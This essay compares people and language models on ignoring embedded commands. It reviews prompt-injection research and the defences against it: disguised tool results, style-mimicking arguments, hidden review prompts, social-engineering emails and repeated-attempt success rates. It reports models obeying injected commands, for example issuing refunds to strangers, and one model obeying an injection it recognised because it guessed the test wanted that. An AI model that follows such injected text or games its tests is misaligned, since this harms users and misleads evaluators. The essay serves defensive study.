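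Without any separation, even a perfect reader would sometimes fail. Suppose the translator gets her work as plain text on a single page, and consider two cases:

- The client writes "Translate this letter. Leave out the second paragraph." The letter follows.
- The client writes only "Translate this letter." The letter itself begins "Leave out the second paragraph."

If the two pages are identical, the translator has to do the same thing in both cases. If she leaves the paragraph out, she is wrong in the second case, and if she translates it, she is wrong in the first. She could ask the client, but that helps only if his answer comes by a route that the letter's author can't use.

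So a reader can't be robust if she has only one stream to go on and outsiders can write anything in it that her employer could. People aren't a counterexample, because they are rarely in that position. At best, the human case shows that a little separation is enough when the reader uses it well.

In principle, language models have rough equivalents of the translator's memory of who gave her the letter and of her settled goals. Developers divide a model's input into roles with tags, which show whether a passage came from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web search. The software adds these tags, and outsiders aren't supposed to be able to. Reading a web page also doesn't change what the model learned in training.

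### Does the model use the label?

A small test suggests that at least one recent model does. Fisher, who runs a one-man AI alignment company, describes it in the blog post *Role Boundary Plasticity*. A user asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about the weather in Boston, and the model looked it up with a tool. When the tool's result included a command to ignore the question and reply with a code word, the model ignored the command in all six trials. It obeyed the same command all six times when it came as a user message.

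This is how a robust reader should behave, because the user is entitled to ask for a silly code word and whoever wrote the weather report isn't. Six trials of each kind is very few, but luck is a poor explanation for the contrast. If the source made no difference, and six of the 12 trials were going to end in obedience anyway, the chance that those six would be exactly the user messages is

1 ÷ C(12, 6) = 1 ÷ 924 ≈ 0.001

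This is Fisher's exact test, the same test used earlier on the secretaries' memos, and it is named after a different Fisher. The zero is less certain, because even if Opus 5 obeyed such tool results a third of the time, it would ignore six in a row about 9 percent of the time.

Fisher then disguised the command in the tool's result as the start of a new user message. Opus 5 obeyed 33 percent of the time with one disguise and 83 percent with another. It still never obeyed the same wording without a disguise. Apparently the model's obedience depended on who seemed to be speaking, and an outsider could fake that.

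Fisher was following up *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which examined how models internally keep track of who is speaking. The researchers put each passage of ordinary web text inside five different tags in turn, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same each time, the probe could learn only the tags' effects on that activity.

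Next, Ye and colleagues put the tag for tool results on real user messages. In four models, the probe still gave an average probability of between 76 and 88 percent that the text came from a user. If the models had gone by the tag, the probe should have classified the messages as tool text. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, where text that sounds like a trusted speaker gets that speaker's authority regardless of its tag.

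Role confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make a model send a private file to a stranger, the command stayed the same but the text around it varied. The attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when the probe measured the least confusion and 70 percent when it measured the most.

In one experiment, Ye and colleagues gave models an argument for granting a forbidden request, written in the style of their own reasoning. The argument worked about 63 percent of the time when it was plausible and 60 percent when it was absurd (for example, that the request was fine because the user was wearing a green shirt). When the researchers reworded the arguments to remove the style but keep the meaning, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

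That is much better evidence of mindless compliance than anything Langer found at the copying machine. The form of the reasoning mattered a great deal and its content hardly at all. People can also mistake a suggestion for their own idea, as those who named the three of diamonds did. But the translator would be unlikely to mistake a paragraph in someone else's letter for something she had just thought.

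The probe results come from four fairly small models, and larger ones may keep better track. Opus 5's refusal to obey the undisguised tool result is a hopeful sign. The model may have recognised the text as a tool result, but it may instead have learned from training that text like this is usually an attack. Ye and colleagues think current defences mostly work in the second way, which would leave models exposed to attacks unlike those in their training. A human translator, by contrast, can tell that "Burn this after reading" isn't addressed to them without having seen that instruction before.

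In one of Fisher's comparisons across 16 models, the models obeyed 85 of 96 commands to add the code word to their answer, but only 33 of 96 to give the code word instead of an answer. Readers of warning labels likewise seem to follow an instruction more readily when it fits what they are already doing. This tendency in models is bad for users, because a thief would prefer the assistant to obey the command and still finish its work normally.

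The other result resembles the behavior of Orne's participants, who tried to work out what the experimenter wanted. The model Qwen3.5 identified the command as a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials but obeyed it in 39 of those 62. Some of its reasoning included the conclusion that giving the code word would pass the test. Fisher points out that such results may measure a model's guess about the test rather than whether it respects the user's authority. He also found and corrected four mistakes in his scoring and design, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

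### Is a learned boundary good enough?

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that training can ever fully solve the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post the Centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into an ordinary box on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

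David C argues that a language model has no such division. It predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. Nothing in that process inherently separates instructions from data, though developers can train a model to favour some passages over others. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

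The human case shows a gap in this reasoning. The translator learned to tell orders from other text, and she does it well, even though her eyes don't have separate cells for orders and letters. The lack of a built-in boundary therefore doesn't prove that a reader can't learn a reliable one.

But David C mainly wants guarantees, and human readers can't provide them. Sending a database its commands separately from the visitor's input protects it whatever the visitor types, but a reader's learned habit of ignoring commands works only until someone finds an exception. The managers who obeyed the fake policeman had presumably been good at ignoring strange requests until then.

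Schneier and Raghavan are less consistent about whether prompt injection can be solved. In their essay they call it unsolvable, but they also say nobody knows whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted text through one channel could be immune. The second statement is easier to defend. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, July 2026) that prevention is impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader replied that the proof people usually cite for this is about something else, and that a model with a different design might not have the weakness.

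### People and models given the same text

A direct comparison would give people and models the same embedded commands and count how many each obeyed. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They showed people two short texts and asked for a yes or no. People usually had to say whether the second text followed from the first, but the wording between the texts varied. The study had 504 participants after removing those who had rushed.

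Some participants saw an irrelevant sentence between the texts, such as a remark that single-family zoning is bad for American cities. They ignored it and did the usual task about as well as people who had proper instructions. Others saw what the researchers called a misleading instruction, such as a question about whether the first text was in French, and mostly answered that question. The older models in the study often did the usual task anyway, though GPT-4 behaved more like the people. All of these models are now long out of date.

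The human results don't quite apply to stray commands. A remark about zoning isn't a command, so nobody had to resist it. The "misleading" instructions misled people only about how the researchers would score the answers. They were the only instructions on the page and came from the people paying for the work, so following them was sensible. Webson and colleagues show that people are good at finding the task on a page, which the translator also has to do, but they didn't test what happens when a stranger adds a second task.

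Scientific conferences have run a much larger test on models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML, a machine learning conference, caught reviewers who used a language model after agreeing not to. The organisers hid an instruction in every paper telling any model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use the right pair by chance. Most of the leading models they tested beforehand obeyed more than 80 percent of the time.

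The organisers found 795 reviews by people who had broken their agreement, and rejected 497 papers because of it. These figures don't show that people are better than models at ignoring the instruction, because a person reading the paper normally couldn't see it. The reviewers who broke the agreement submitted reviews with the planted phrases still in them, so they either didn't notice anything odd or didn't mind.

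At least two reviewers did see such an instruction when another conference, NeurIPS, used the same trick in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer saw it because he had converted a paper into a Word document. He assumed the authors were trying to manipulate the review and initially rejected their paper. He changed his mind after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and learning that other reviewers had found them too. Sara Atito spotted the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing, and in her own.

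Auer took the command as evidence about whoever had written it, as one would want a model to do. But he was wrong about who had written it, and his mistake hurt the authors at first. These are also only two people, and both thought the trick was a bad idea and were happy to discuss it. A reviewer who saw the instruction and obeyed it would have had less reason to tell a journalist.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, took 1,000 older conference papers and added either a sentence telling the reader to give the paper high scores or one telling the reader to give it low scores. With no added sentence, GPT-5-mini rated 54 percent of the papers worth accepting. The request for high scores raised this to 100 percent, and the request for low scores cut it to zero. Human reviewers had rated 43 percent of the papers positively, but here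 too they had read them without either sentence.

The test was also hard for the models because Keuper put the sentence at the start of the user's message, before the paper, so they had little evidence that it didn't come from the user. Several models barely reacted to it, but most of those also failed to follow the format Keuper had asked for, so their resistance is weak evidence that they could tell the stray command from the user's instructions.

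Most prompt injections on the open web would be no use for comparing people and models, because people wouldn't see them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other collections of pages, and confirmed about 15,000 injections. Around 70 percent were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. When the researchers tested 13 models on such pages, some smaller models obeyed up to 8 percent of the time if they got the page as plain text. If the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. This suggests that models, like the translator, do better when they can tell which part of the page the words came from.

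A fair experiment would hire human assistants and give them the same inbox as the models, with the same visible commands. Half of the people would get their employer's request in person and the emails on a screen. The other half would get both in one long typed transcript, with only labels to show who wrote what. If the second group obeyed the embedded commands much more often, that would show how much people depend on knowing where a text came from. Until someone runs this experiment, the claim that people are better than models at ignoring embedded commands is plausible but mostly untested.

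### One attempt and a thousand

The best recent models resist nearly all ordinary attacks. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker's chance of success against Opus 5 was 0.2 percent with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15, according to Schneier on Security. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, 3.77 percent of attacks placed in material such as emails and web pages worked against Sol.

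Those figures date from July and August 2026, and Anthropic has since released newer models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the company's September system card (the safety report that comes with a model), says resistance to this kind of injection has improved again. It also says Mythos 5.1 is relatively weak in two ways: it accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify, and it cooperates with misuse. The accounts clerk shares the first weakness.

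The 0.2 percent rate isn't directly comparable to the hospital staff's click rate, so it doesn't show that models are now safer than nurses. A click isn't full obedience, and the researchers who wrote the hospital's emails weren't adjusting them to fool a particular nurse.

A low rate per attempt can also be misleading by itself. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

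1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a model resists 99.9 percent of attempts, so that *p* is 0.001. An attacker who tries 1,000 times has a chance of

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing, and one success may be all the attacker needs.

Real attempts aren't independent, as the table shows. The last column gives the formula's prediction based on the single-attempt success rate. Figures for the two older models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat.

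| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 0.2 percent | 2.0 percent within 15 | 3.0 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 percent | 20.0 percent within 15 | 37.6 percent |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 percent | 33.6 percent within 10 | 38.2 percent |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 percent | 63 percent within 100 | 99.2 percent |
| Opus 4.6, using a screen like a person | 17.8 percent | 78.6 percent within 200 | Almost 100 percent |

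In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts. This is probably because some situations are easy to attack and others are hard, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is likely to be facing a hard one. In the extreme case of Opus 4.6, the attack often succeeded when the model was working through a screen, but failed all 200 times in a restricted programming task.

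The table still shows why average robustness differs from worst-case robustness. A reader who resists most of the commands she meets is robust on average, but she is robust in the worst case only if nobody can find a command that works on her, however long they try. Ye and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which human testers routinely got past the defenses of models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

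The second premise of the argument from people is about averages. People seldom obey stray commands partly because most of those commands aren't designed to fool them. "Burn this after reading", for example, wasn't written to fool a translator. A message that is designed to fool people usually works on somebody if it is sent to enough of them. The calculation above applies to 1,000 employees who each get one email as well as to 1,000 attempts on one model.

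People have one advantage over models because they differ from one another. In the hospital trial, fewer than a third of the staff clicked on any given email. Every copy of a model has the same training, so an attack that works on one person's assistant has a good chance of working on another's until the developer changes the model.

### Limiting what a fooled reader can do

If some attacks will always succeed, it makes sense to limit the damage. OpenAI's post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) says the most effective attacks now look like social engineering. Its example is a polite work email about a company restructuring. The email claims that the assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve and process employee profiles, and also tells it to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in 50 percent of tests with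 one particular user request.

OpenAI compares the model to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Her employer expects some customers to lie to her, so its software caps how much she can refund. Similarly, when ChatGPT is about to send an outsider something it learned in a conversation, a separate check is supposed to detect this and either ask the user or block it. Such limits would have been useful in one of Fisher's tests, in which models with a refund tool sent a stranger $500 in 34 of 144 trials.

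The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to a similar comparison that OpenAI made in December 2025. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust and haste, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the model. Users can learn to spot scams, but only the company can fix the model. On this view, the comparison makes it seem acceptable for models to fall for tricks because people do.

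The objection is right about responsibility. Human failings don't excuse those of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI can redesign its models in a way that a hospital can't redesign its nurses. The contrast between the two weaknesses is less clear. Deceiving a model about who is speaking is much like deceiving a clerk about who approved an invoice, although a green shirt wouldn't convince a clerk. Training also helps people much less than The Decoder implies. In the hospital trial it barely reduced clicking, while a few months of development cut the success rate of 15 attempts on Anthropic's Opus models from 5.5 to 2.0 percent.

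The advice to limit the damage doesn't depend on the comparison. David C rejects the idea that prompt injection is a bug like any other, but he recommends much the same thing. He likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more power than that person has. A stranger who sends an email can't forward the contents of the inbox, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

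This is channel separation applied to actions instead of words. The email can still mislead the model, but it can't change which actions the model is able to take. This makes the assistant less useful, since people often want it to read an email and then act on it.

Outside checks seem to help in practice. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.7 percent of the time without such checks. With one check on incoming text and another on dangerous actions, none succeeded in 129 test scenarios. But even if one scenario in 50 were vulnerable, there would be about a 7 percent chance of seeing no successes in 129.

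Limits on a model's actions can't help when the harm is in the words it writes. Suppose a sentence hidden in a bad paper leads a model to give it a glowing review. Writing a review is what the user asked for, so rules against sending money or leaking secrets wouldn't prevent it. An editor who wants to know whether the praise is deserved has to trust the model or read the paper.
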